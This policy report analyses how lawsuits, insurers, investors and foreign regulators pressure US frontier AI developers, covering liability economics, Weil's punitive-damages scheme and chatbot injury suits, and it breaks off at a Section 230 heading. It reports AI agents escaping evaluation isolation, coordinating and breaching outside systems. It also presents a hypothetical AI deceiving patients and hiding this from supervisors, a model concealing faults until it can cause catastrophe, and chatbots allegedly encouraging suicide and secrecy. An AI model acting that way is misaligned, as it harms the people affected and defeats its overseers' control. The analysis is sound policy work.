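# Litigation, insurers, investors and foreign regulators as pressure on AI developers

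## What the pressures are and how to judge them

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best-known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, all of them American. No US federal statute sets rules for how they test such models for dangerous abilities, how they guard them, or when they must keep them off the market. Other parties can still put pressure on careless developers. People who suffer harm and state attorneys general can sue. Insurers can refuse coverage or attach conditions to it, investors can demand an honest account of the risks, and foreign governments can impose rules on American firms that sell in their markets. The question is whether these parties can get developers to do what a national safety law would require, above all the work that prevents mass harm.

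### The federal position

As of 4 December 2026, Congress has passed no law on frontier safety. Lawyers at Cravath, Swaine & Moore, interviewed for Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), said that the US has no comprehensive federal AI statute, that the body of state law is growing, and that the President is trying to limit what states may enact. President Biden issued an executive order on AI oversight in 2023, but Donald Trump rescinded it soon after returning to office, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework. Its requests, as listed in WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, concerned children, electricity costs, intellectual property, censorship and public education, but not catastrophic risk.

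Trump's stated reason is economic. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the executive order he signed on 2 June, attributes American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The order does ask developers to let federal agencies examine their strongest models for up to 30 days before wider release, down from 90 in an earlier draft. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* explains that participation is voluntary, that the National Security Agency sets the classified threshold for which models qualify, and that section three rules out mandatory licensing. Officials finished the testing framework by early August and kept it confidential. Neither they nor the companies have to publish results or say who took part, according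 to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, though OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to disclose that his company had submitted its Astra model.

Calling the framework "voluntary" needs some qualification. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) was calling the unpublished framework a de facto licensing system. The administration has also imposed export controls on one leading developer, and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, has said it would probably do so again to a company that did not "cooperate". The Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* reports both the controls and Michael's statement, and objects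 that no statute sets the limits of this power, no published threshold defines a breach, and no agency clearly has the job of checking compliance. Cato is a libertarian think tank concerned mainly with censorship, but its objection also applies to safety, because a developer can hardly plan its safety spending around a standard that officials may change without telling anyone.

### The agent incidents of 2026

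Much of the year's politics followed from a few security breaches. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own using software tools) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-source models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI concluded that the agents were probably its own, running in an internal evaluation, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, investigated independently. It reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

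On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its own models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. Malicious software from one of the models had run on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). A fourth case followed in September. By the end of that month, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) had described Anthropic's four cases alongside incidents at OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they paused some of their work for a time.

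The Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's first three began inside tests, when no customer was using a product. Rules and lawsuits that attach to products on the market are therefore hard to apply to them. The first bill to follow the Hugging Face breach, the AI Kill Switch Act, has this problem. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public disclosure. It would require developers to report serious incidents within 15 days and to keep the ability to shut their systems down. But the bill covers systems that a company offers to third parties, and it counts only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out. (Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a system misbehave.) Under that wording, the reporting duty would probably not have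 covered the Hugging Face breach.

### The accord and the inquiries

The President responded on 29 September by signing the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI, with the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes its four layers. First, each company is to monitor its models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and to prevent them from gaining unintended access to technical systems. Second, an internal team checks that these controls work. Third, an independent outside auditor checks them again. Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives the reports.

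The accord's terms are close to what a safety law might contain, but it has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it also doesn't establish a common auditor or a single testing method, and the signatories are to work out standards among themselves.

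After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. According to the statement carried in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, they "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same January date. The White House described the December date as one the companies had agreed to, but *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a deadline that the White House set. Nobody has announced a penalty for missing it.

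Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, the body that met the companies, on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It must report to the President within 120 days, by about the start of February. According to Baker Botts, its tasks include considering how existing liability laws could be used to hold AI companies to account. The administration, which does not want a safety statute, is therefore considering the courts as a possible substitute.

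Other parts of the federal government have been less friendly to developers than the accord might suggest. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies. Baker Botts expects it to compel documents and executive testimony, and connects the tougher enforcement with the summer's breaches. That connection may be loose, because Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (September 2026) that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. If so, the breach may have widened the investigation but cannot have started it. Because the FTC pursues deception, it can punish a false claim about safety more easily than weak safety work that a company never boasted about. The Cato Institute adds that the FTC also intends to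 treat ideological bias in AI as a deceptive practice, which is unrelated to catastrophe.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach (Axios, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*, September 2026). A senator can obtain records and embarrass executives but cannot order a company to contain its agents. The Justice Department also has a task force. Under its founding memorandum, its job is both to coordinate enforcement and to advise on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

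Congress may yet regulate frontier AI. Democrats won both chambers in November and take over in January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues count three serious frontier bills, each of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. They rate the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, as the strongest. It would place government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. But most of its measures would start only after 18 months, so even if it passed in January 2027, they would not take effect until mid-2028. Passage is itself doubtful, and divided government makes both the scope and the timing of any law uncertain, according to Crowell & Moring's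 *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). For at least the next two years or so, much of the pressure on developers is therefore likely to come from elsewhere.

### State laws need a separate account

Some states have passed AI laws where Congress has not. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, also aimed at frontier models, takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Crowell & Moring, Illinois goes further with SB 315 by requiring safety audits, while other states require only transparency plans and incident reports.

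These are safety statutes, and their effects should not be credited to plaintiffs, insurers or investors. If a developer publishes a catastrophic-risk plan in 2026, the simplest explanation is that California requires one. A lawsuit or insurance policy deserves the credit only if the developer did something no state law required, did it before the law applied, or did it under an order or contract that specifies the practice. The influence of litigation can be hard to separate from that of the statutes because the same official may use both. California's attorney general enforces SB 53 and can also sue a developer under ordinary consumer-protection law. Only the consumer-protection suits are evidence of what litigation can do without a safety statute.

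### The four kinds of pressure

Litigation works largely through tort law, which lets an injured party sue whoever caused the harm for compensation. Users and bereaved families bring such suits. State attorneys general sue on the public's behalf, and authors and publishers sue under copyright law over the use of their work. A plaintiff whose case reaches discovery can obtain internal documents, and a court can sometimes order a company to change its conduct as well as pay.

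Insurers act before harm occurs. In underwriting, an insurer decides whether to cover a risk, at what price and on what conditions, and it can ask for proof of safety work before it signs. It can also write an exclusion, a clause that removes a kind of loss from the policy. The developer then bears that loss itself, and the insurer has no reason to inspect how the developer manages the risk.

Investors depend on disclosure. Before a company can sell shares to the American public, it must file a registration statement, the S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission and describe the risks that could hurt the investment. Shareholders can later vote on resolutions, sell their shares, or sue over misleading statements. They act to protect the value of their shares, which only partly overlaps with protecting public safety.

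Of these pressures, foreign regulators can make demands most like those of a national legislature. The European Union's AI Act imposes safety duties on developers of the most capable models, whatever their nationality, and the European Commission can demand their records and fine them. The Act's reach depends on developers wanting to sell in Europe and on how much friction with the US government European governments will accept.

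### Two tests

Developers do many things that go by the name of safety. The ones that matter here are catastrophic-risk practices, meaning what a developer does to prevent mass harm:

- testing models for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks;
- containing agents, so that a model under test cannot reach outside systems;
- securing model weights, the files that a thief would need in order to run the model;
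- safeguards against misuse, such as blocking users who seek help with a weapon;
- reporting incidents promptly to authorities and to those affected;
- letting outsiders evaluate models and check the developer's own findings;
- holding back a model that the developer cannot make safe enough.

Safety relevance is how much a pressure affects these practices rather than other conduct. It is high when a court order, insurance condition or regulation requires one of them and someone checks that the developer complies, including before release. It is low when the pressure changes something else, such as what a company pays for training data or how a chatbot talks to teenagers. Such changes may be worthwhile, but they would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from getting into Hugging Face. Many pressures fall in between, such as a general fear of lawsuits, which might enlarge a testing budget, though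 outsiders would struggle to tell whether it had.

Durability is how well a pressure survives political change, settlement, lobbying and the developer's own countermeasures. An appeal court ruling that later plaintiffs can cite would score high, as would a legal duty backed by fines in a market the developer cannot afford to leave. A confidential settlement scores low because the company pays once and the legal question stays open. An insurer's condition also scores low if a rich developer can avoid it by setting aside its own money to cover losses.

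A pressure can do well on one test and badly on the other. The White House accord directly addresses containment and outside evaluation, but it depends on the goodwill of six companies and one President. A copyright judgment might bind a developer for decades without making any model less dangerous.

A pressure could also be highly relevant to catastrophic risk but make it worse. Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the developers' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development, and the firm thinks the accord's promise of regular meetings to set standards may raise similar concerns. If those suits succeed, rivals will find it legally riskier to agree to hold back a dangerous model.

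## How expected liability becomes safety spending, and why catastrophes break the link

The prospect of a lawsuit can change what a company does before any harm occurs. If a developer expects to pay for the damage its models cause, preventing that damage saves it money. This effect, called deterrence, is the main reason to think tort law could partly substitute for a safety statute. Deterrence can work well for harms that a company is able to pay for, but it works badly for catastrophes because no company could pay for the damage.

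### The developer's calculation

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, set out the standard model in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). With the letters slightly changed, a firm chooses how much to spend on care so as to minimise this sum:

x + p(x) · q · min(H, A)

- x is what the firm spends on care, such as testing a model for dangerous capabilities.
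- p(x) is the chance that the firm causes harm. It falls as x rises, though each extra dollar reduces it by less.
- q is the chance that the firm is held liable if the harm occurs. Shavell used it for the chance of a suit. Here it also includes the chance that the suit succeeds.
- H is the harm in dollars.
- A is the most that the firm can pay, and min(H, A) is whichever of H and A is smaller.

The sum is therefore the cost of care plus the damages the firm expects to pay. Society's costs are x + p(x) · H, the cost of care plus the expected harm. The two match only if courts always hold the firm liable and it can pay in full. In that case, the firm keeps spending on care until another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected harm, which also minimizes society's costs. Otherwise it spends too little. Once H exceeds A, a further increase in H gives the firm no financial reason to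 spend more on care.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the gap can be. Suppose a developer has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion loss, and a precaution costing $400 million a year would halve that chance. The precaution would reduce the expected loss from $1 billion a year to $500 million, so society would gain $500 million for $400 million. But if the developer can pay at most $100 billion, the precaution would cut its expected damages only from $100 million a year to $50 million, even if courts were certain to hold it liable. The developer would therefore decline to spend $400 million on the precaution.

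The precaution would be worth its price to the developer only if it could pay at least $800 billion in damages. If the developer also had an even chance of escaping liability, no amount of wealth would make the precaution worthwhile.

Executives have other reasons to avoid a catastrophe, including their own survival. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, accepted this in a 2024 podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, but argued that the developer would still feel far less of the loss than the world would. For example, a company could think it worth taking a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world for an even chance of making $100 billion, even though the bet would be terrible for everyone else.

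Liability still gives developers some reason to guard against catastrophes. The developer in the example would buy an equally effective precaution if it cost less than $50 million. It might also buy a more expensive one that prevented enough ordinary harm as well. Better containment of agents, for instance, could prevent many small break-ins as well as one enormous one, and preventing the small ones might justify the cost.

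### The judgment-proof problem

Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof when it cannot pay what a court orders. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) applies the term to anyone whose liability exceeds their assets, including large firms. Someone with $30,000 treats a possible liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000.

Such a firm takes too little care and also engages in activities it should avoid. Shavell's example is a utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The equivalent for a frontier developer is training or releasing a model it should have held back.

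The legal standard makes some difference. A firm that takes reasonable care avoids liability under negligence, but under strict liability it still pays for any harm it causes. Shavell shows that negligence therefore gives a judgment-proof firm a stronger incentive to take care. In the example, if courts counted the $400 million precaution as part of reasonable care, buying it would save the developer the whole $100 million in expected damages. That saving is twice what it would be under strict liability, but still only a quarter of the precaution's price.

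A judgment-proof firm also has less reason to buy insurance. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that victims would otherwise bear. The law can make insurance compulsory, but *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) found that this tends to improve care only when insurers can observe how careful their customers are.

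His 1986 article also considers other remedies. Courts could extend liability to a parent company with more money, though in the example even the parent would need $800 billion. Criminal law could threaten managers with prison. Or the state could regulate safety directly, which would require the statute that Congress has not passed.

### When regulation does better than liability

Shavell compared liability and regulation more generally in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), published in the Journal of Legal Studies in 1984. He identified four considerations: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm can pay for the harm, whether it might escape a suit, and what each system costs to run.

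Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the firm, which is often an advantage because developers know their own models better than any agency does. But developers disagree about the danger, and a company that underestimates a risk will spend too little on preventing it, whatever the courts threaten. In Shavell's model, the regulator may know facts that firms don't, and regulation does better than liability when those facts make the risk much larger than firms believe. Intelligence agencies, for instance, may know more than OpenAI about who is trying to build a biological weapon.

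Developers' limited ability to pay for a catastrophe favours regulation over liability, because a rule that requires a precaution before release works the same way whether the developer has $1 billion or $1 trillion.

The chance of escaping a suit depends on the kind of harm. Shavell had in mind illnesses that are hard to trace to a cause, or losses spread so thinly that nobody finds it worthwhile to sue. An AI agent that breaks into a company's servers is likely to leave better evidence than a carcinogen, and the victim has a reason to sue. But if a terrorist uses a model's advice to make a pathogen, the developer can argue that the terrorist caused the harm and that the advice was available elsewhere.

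Liability costs less to run than inspection, because courts act only after someone is hurt, while inspectors must be paid every year. But there are so few frontier developers to inspect that the saving is trivial compared with the losses at stake.

Ability to pay is therefore decisive for catastrophes. Shavell's numerical example illustrates how quickly it starts to matter. He assumed possible harms ranging from $10,000 to $100,000. When firms had $80,000 and a 90% chance of facing suit, liability did better than a uniform safety standard. When they had $60,000 and a 50% chance, the standard did better, and adding liability to it achieved nothing. The worst harm in that second case was less than twice the firm's assets, compared with ten times in the developer example. The comparison is rough, because the result also depends on how fast care reduces risk and how much firms differ, but it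 points strongly towards regulation.

Shavell concludes that combining regulation with liability is generally best, because a regulator can set a minimum standard and the fear of lawsuits can push riskier firms above it. Frontier developers mostly face lawsuits without a federal minimum, and lawsuits deter the largest harms least.

### Weil's proposal: charge for the catastrophe that nearly happened

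Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large to compensate. He proposes making developers pay for that risk before a disaster happens. When a model causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse, the court would award punitive damages (damages on top of compensation) to reflect the larger danger.

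In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces them and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred patients suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in all. The court finds that deploying the system also created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. That risk has an expected cost of $2 billion, which the court divides among the patients, so each receives $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000.

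Weil gives the general formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. A plaintiff's punitive award, S, is

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm that is too large to compensate, which was $2 billion in the drug trial. CP is the plaintiff's own compensation, and CT is all the compensable harm the developer could expect to cause, so CP / CT is the plaintiff's share. The last fraction, EP / EA, adjusts for how closely the plaintiff's injury is connected to the catastrophic risk. EP measures how far precautions against that injury would also reduce the risk. If halving the injury also halves the risk, EP is 1, and if it cuts the risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average EP across all the compensable harms. Injuries more closely connected to the catastrophic risk therefore bring larger awards.

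In the earlier example, a 0.1% chance of a $1 trillion loss would lead to a $1 billion charge, which a developer with $100 billion can pay. The precaution costs $400 million and would halve the charge, saving the developer $500 million, so the developer would now buy it.

Besides punitive damages, Weil wants strict liability, because negligence requires the plaintiff to identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take, and nobody yet knows how to make these systems reliably safe. Courts also judge negligence narrowly. They ask whether a driver was speeding, not whether the trip was worth the danger to pedestrians, and they are similarly unlikely to ask whether a developer should have built the model at all.

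Product liability has a different gap. It applies to commercial sellers, so it doesn't cover a developer that runs a model for its own purposes. This gap matters because the Hugging Face breach began in an internal evaluation. Weil proposes that courts treat training and deploying certain AI systems as "abnormally dangerous" activities, which already carry strict liability. He thinks existing doctrine permits this but doesn't expect courts to do it unprompted.

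### Objections and replies

The most immediate obstacle is the law. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, which is harder to prove than negligence, and the Supreme Court has used the Constitution's due process clause to limit how far they may exceed compensation. In the drug trial, they are 200 times the compensation. Weil replies that state legislatures could remove the malice requirement, and that a clear statute would give developers the fair warning that due process requires. He acknowledged to AXRP that judges did not follow a related argument for reforming punitive damages that Shavell and the economist A. Mitchell Polinsky made decades ago. He has not given up on the plan, and Harvard College (2026) announced a February talk by him on the same combination of strict liability, punitive damages and compulsory insurance.

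A jury would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that never happened, and experts disagree enormously about such probabilities. Weil answers that regulators must make the same estimate, at least implicitly, and must make it earlier, before a failure has given them any evidence. Organisations such as METR could test the model for specific routes to catastrophe. Weil also argues that juries needn't be accurate as long as their estimates aren't consistently too high or too low, because developers respond to the average award they expect.

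That last reply is weaker than the others. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that mistakes by courts make litigation unpredictable, and that this risk discourages even careful firms from useful activity. For example, a court might award $2 billion when it could as easily have awarded $200 million or $20 billion. Their remedy is to set safety standards in advance and reduce the penalties for firms that comply, in some cases to nothing. Weil, by contrast, accepts safety rules but wants each statute to expressly preserve tort claims.

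The scheme also depends on near misses. A sufficiently capable model might hide its faults until it could do catastrophic damage, leaving no smaller case to bring, which Weil calls a real concern. If only half of the dangerous deployments led to a near miss, and each near miss brought the same $1 billion award, the precaution in the example would save the developer an expected $250 million, and the developer would again decline to take it. The formula can correct for this, because rarer compensable harm makes CT smaller and the award larger. But if a near miss came to light in only one of every 200 dangerous deployments, the award would have to be $200 billion, and the developer would again be judgment-proof.

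The agent breaches of 2026 are some evidence that near misses happen and come to light. It is much less clear whether those breaches revealed a risk of uninsurable harm. Under Weil's scheme, a jury would have to decide that based on what the developer knew or should have known at the time.

A developer might also respond by eliminating small, embarrassing failures without making a catastrophe any less likely. Weil's formula discourages this up to a point, because preventing some of the small harms does not reduce total punitive damages while the larger risk remains. But he acknowledges that a developer that prevents *every* compensable harm pays nothing, however large the remaining risk. That would be the most dangerous outcome, because the warnings that small failures provide would also disappear.

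For developers who don't believe in catastrophic risk, Weil relies on compulsory insurance that rises with a model's capabilities, because a company that dismissed the danger would still have to persuade an insurer. But the insurance market may be too small. In 2024 he understood that policies tended to be capped at around $10 billion, compared with the $1 trillion threshold in his paper. He wanted any risk above the insurable limit to count towards punitive damages.

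Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argue that tort law should mainly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives, and that strict liability could hold back innovation. Weil replies that strict liability would discourage only projects whose risks exceed their benefits, and that subsidies are a better way to reward useful research than letting developers impose risks on other people. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict liability would add to coverage that duplicates other insurance, and that the extra cost could leave potential victims worse off if the gain in safety were small. This is a serious objection for everyday injuries, but it has less force for catastrophes, where the possible gain in safety is far larger and most of the loss is uninsurable anyway.

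Weil also concedes that tort claims cannot address some risks. If one company's open model helps a rival catch up, and a third company then cuts corners and causes a disaster, no court would hold the first company liable. The threat of damages also cannot give a developer the means to keep out a hostile state's hackers. He accepts that direct regulation may be necessary in both cases.

His proposal is the best available answer to the judgment-proof problem within tort law, but it requires legal changes that he does not expect courts to make. Until legislators make them, developers have little financial reason to buy expensive protection against the worst outcomes.

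### What insurers and investors take from liability

The strength of liability also affects two of the other pressures. A liability policy pays what the policyholder owes to others. If a developer owes nothing under the law, the insurer has no liability to price and no reason to ask about safety work. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) directly links companies' questions about cover to the growing number of claims, including the copyright case that Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion.

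Similarly, a company must tell investors about a lawsuit that could cost it billions, but it may not have to disclose a harm that falls entirely on strangers.

In the same invented example, a single change in the law would weaken all three pressures. Suppose Congress capped a developer's total liability at $1 billion. The developer's expected damages from the trillion-dollar loss would fall from $100 million a year to $1 million, and the precaution would save it only $500,000. The fair premium for insuring that liability would fall by 99%, leaving an insurer little reason to spend on inspections. The largest payout investors would have to worry about would fall from $100 billion to $1 billion.

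Pressure from insurers and investors depends only partly on liability. Weak liability removes much of the reason to insure or disclose, but insurers also cover a developer's own losses, such as damage to its data centres, and investors also worry about lost customers and regulatory fines. Strong liability makes insurance and disclosure more likely, but it doesn't guarantee a working insurance market. By April 2026, state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damages from corporate policies, according to a report cited in CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026).

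Foreign regulation does not depend on American tort law, so AI companies would still have duties under European law even if Congress abolished every tort claim against them. A regulator can fine a developer for breaking a rule before anyone is hurt, so the developer weighs the cost of complying against the size of the fine and the chance of getting caught. An even chance of a $1 billion fine makes the $400 million precaution worth buying, because the expected fine is $500 million. The developer can afford the fine, and the regulator does not have to prove who caused a catastrophe.

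## Wrongful-death and injury suits by users and families

In Shavell's model, how strongly tort law deters a developer depends partly on q, the chance that a court makes it pay. Nobody can yet estimate q for injuries involving chatbots. Users and families have been suing since 2024, but as of 4 December 2026 no jury appears to have decided a case against OpenAI or any other chatbot maker. One coordinated proceeding in San Francisco had grown to 33 suits by 1 December, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). On the same day, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families as still learning whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

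A suit can put pressure on a developer long before a verdict. The developer also has a way out at almost every step.

### The complaint

A plaintiff starts a suit by filing a complaint, which lists the alleged facts and the legal claims they support. *Raine v. OpenAI, Complaint* (2025) is typical. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, represented by Edelson PC and the Tech Justice Law Project, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco on 26 August. Their complaint alleges that the chatbot encouraged his suicidal thoughts and urged him to hide them from his family.

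The Raines bring seven claims. Four are product liability claims, which allege defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. Strict liability requires proof of a defect but not of carelessness. The Raines also sue under California's Unfair Competition Law. A wrongful-death claim seeks compensation for the parents' own loss, and a "survival" claim seeks damages that Adam himself could have sued for.

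The allegations closest to catastrophic risk concern the May 2024 launch of GPT-4o, the model Adam used. The Raines allege that OpenAI's managers cut short its safety testing, violating the company's own procedures, and overrode recommendations to delay the launch. They accuse Altman personally and have left open the possibility of adding employees and investors who pushed for an early release to the suit. Besides damages, they want a court order requiring safeguards for minors and other vulnerable users.

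So far these are only allegations, which a plaintiff can make in a complaint without first proving them. At this stage the developer faces bad publicity and legal fees, which a company of OpenAI's size can withstand.

Other families soon made similar claims. In November 2025, lawyers asked for a single judge to handle eight of the cases, five of them over the deaths of users aged 16 to 48. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that four of the eight use a theory called negligence per se, under which breaking a law meant to protect people counts as carelessness. The plaintiff therefore needn't show what a reasonable AI company would have done. These four cases rely on a law that makes it a crime to deliberately aid or encourage suicide, and it may be hard to prove that a company acted deliberately when its software produced the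 words.

The range of injuries has also widened. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced a suit over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, and two more for Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who say they are recovering from psychosis caused by ChatGPT. Another plaintiff, James Gates, alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. Prosecutors had charged her with attempted murder but dropped the case for lack of evidence, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

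Plaintiffs may find it harder to recover damages for psychological injuries than for deaths. In December 2025 a federal court in New York dismissed gambling-addiction claims against DraftKings because the state's product liability law requires physical injury. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defence side, treats the decision as a sign that such claims can fail even after plaintiffs get past questions of immunity.

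### Choosing the court

A developer can spend months arguing about where a case belongs before it has to defend its conduct. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy grouped the California state cases as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431, the "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases" (*Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). The group initially had 12 cases, including Raine.

Coordination lets the families share costs, experts and documents, which matters when each is suing one of the richest companies in the world. But it also means that one unfavourable ruling on a shared legal question could defeat many claims at once. Coordination itself does not determine whether the claims have merit.

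OpenAI tried to use the coordinated proceeding to stop a federal case. On 5 August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Greenwich, Connecticut. Lawyers for both families allege that ChatGPT reinforced his delusion that people close to him were plotting against him. Adams's estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in California state court in December (Fortune, 2025), and that case joined the coordinated proceeding. Soelberg's estate sued in federal court on 29 December.

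OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the second case under the Colorado River doctrine, which lets a federal court defer to a similar state case in exceptional circumstances. Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026. He reasoned that a design that encourages violence against others is a different defect from one that encourages self-harm, and that a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risk the company knew about. He also wrote that the defendants "repeatedly misstate the law", according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

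Seeborg decided only that the federal case could continue alongside the state one. He did not rule on whether OpenAI could be liable. Bloomberg Law reported the ruling under the headline *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths* (2026). OpenAI now faces the same legal questions before two judges, and a win before one would not necessarily end the other case.

The fight over location matters even more in the suits over the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed two family members at home and six people at a school, then herself. OpenAI's systems had flagged her ChatGPT account about eight months earlier for "gun violence activity and attack planning", according to the suits described in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026). The company closed the account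 in June 2025 without telling the police, and she opened another.

Survivors, bereaved families, the provincial government and the school district have filed 41 suits over the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting, all now before Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley in federal court in San Francisco. In September OpenAI asked her to send them to British Columbia. It argued that the cases depend on the province's policing, mental-health care, gun laws and schools (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (MLex, 2026) reports that OpenAI also argued that a California court cannot compel most of the witnesses to testify.

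The province answered that the most important evidence, the chat logs and OpenAI's internal reviews, is in the United States (Capriel, 2026, *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*). Each side is right about some of the evidence, but the province's point seems stronger, since the suits are about what OpenAI's staff in California decided to do with the account. British Columbia's own government would rather sue abroad, which is also telling. Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering, so moving the suits to Canada would probably make losing much cheaper for OpenAI. Corley will hear the motion on 17 December.

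### The motion to dismiss

A developer's best chance of escaping a lawsuit completely is a motion to dismiss. The judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether the law would provide a remedy. If it wouldn't, the case ends before the developer has to hand over internal records. OpenAI and other chatbot makers have several arguments at this stage, most of which remain unsettled.

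#### Is a chatbot a product?

Product liability generally does not apply to services. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in the coordinated cases, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). In the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI describes it as a constantly changing online service rather than a fixed, tangible product. If judges agree, the families will lose their strict liability claims and have to prove negligence, which is difficult because the industry has few accepted standards of care.

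The leading decision is Garcia v. Character Technologies, a case against a start-up rather than a frontier developer. *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that a 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after using the company's Character.AI chatbot, which allegedly sent him sexually suggestive messages and asked whether "he had a plan". In May 2025 a federal judge allowed the claims of defective design and failure to warn to go ahead.

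Lawyers disagree about how much the judge decided. National Law Review reports that she treated the chatbot as a product because the allegations concerned particular design features. Mondaq reports that the question of whether it was a product remained open. Either way, she ruled only on the allegations, and the parties settled before she reached the merits. Other judges may find her reasoning persuasive but don't have to follow it.

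#### Section 230

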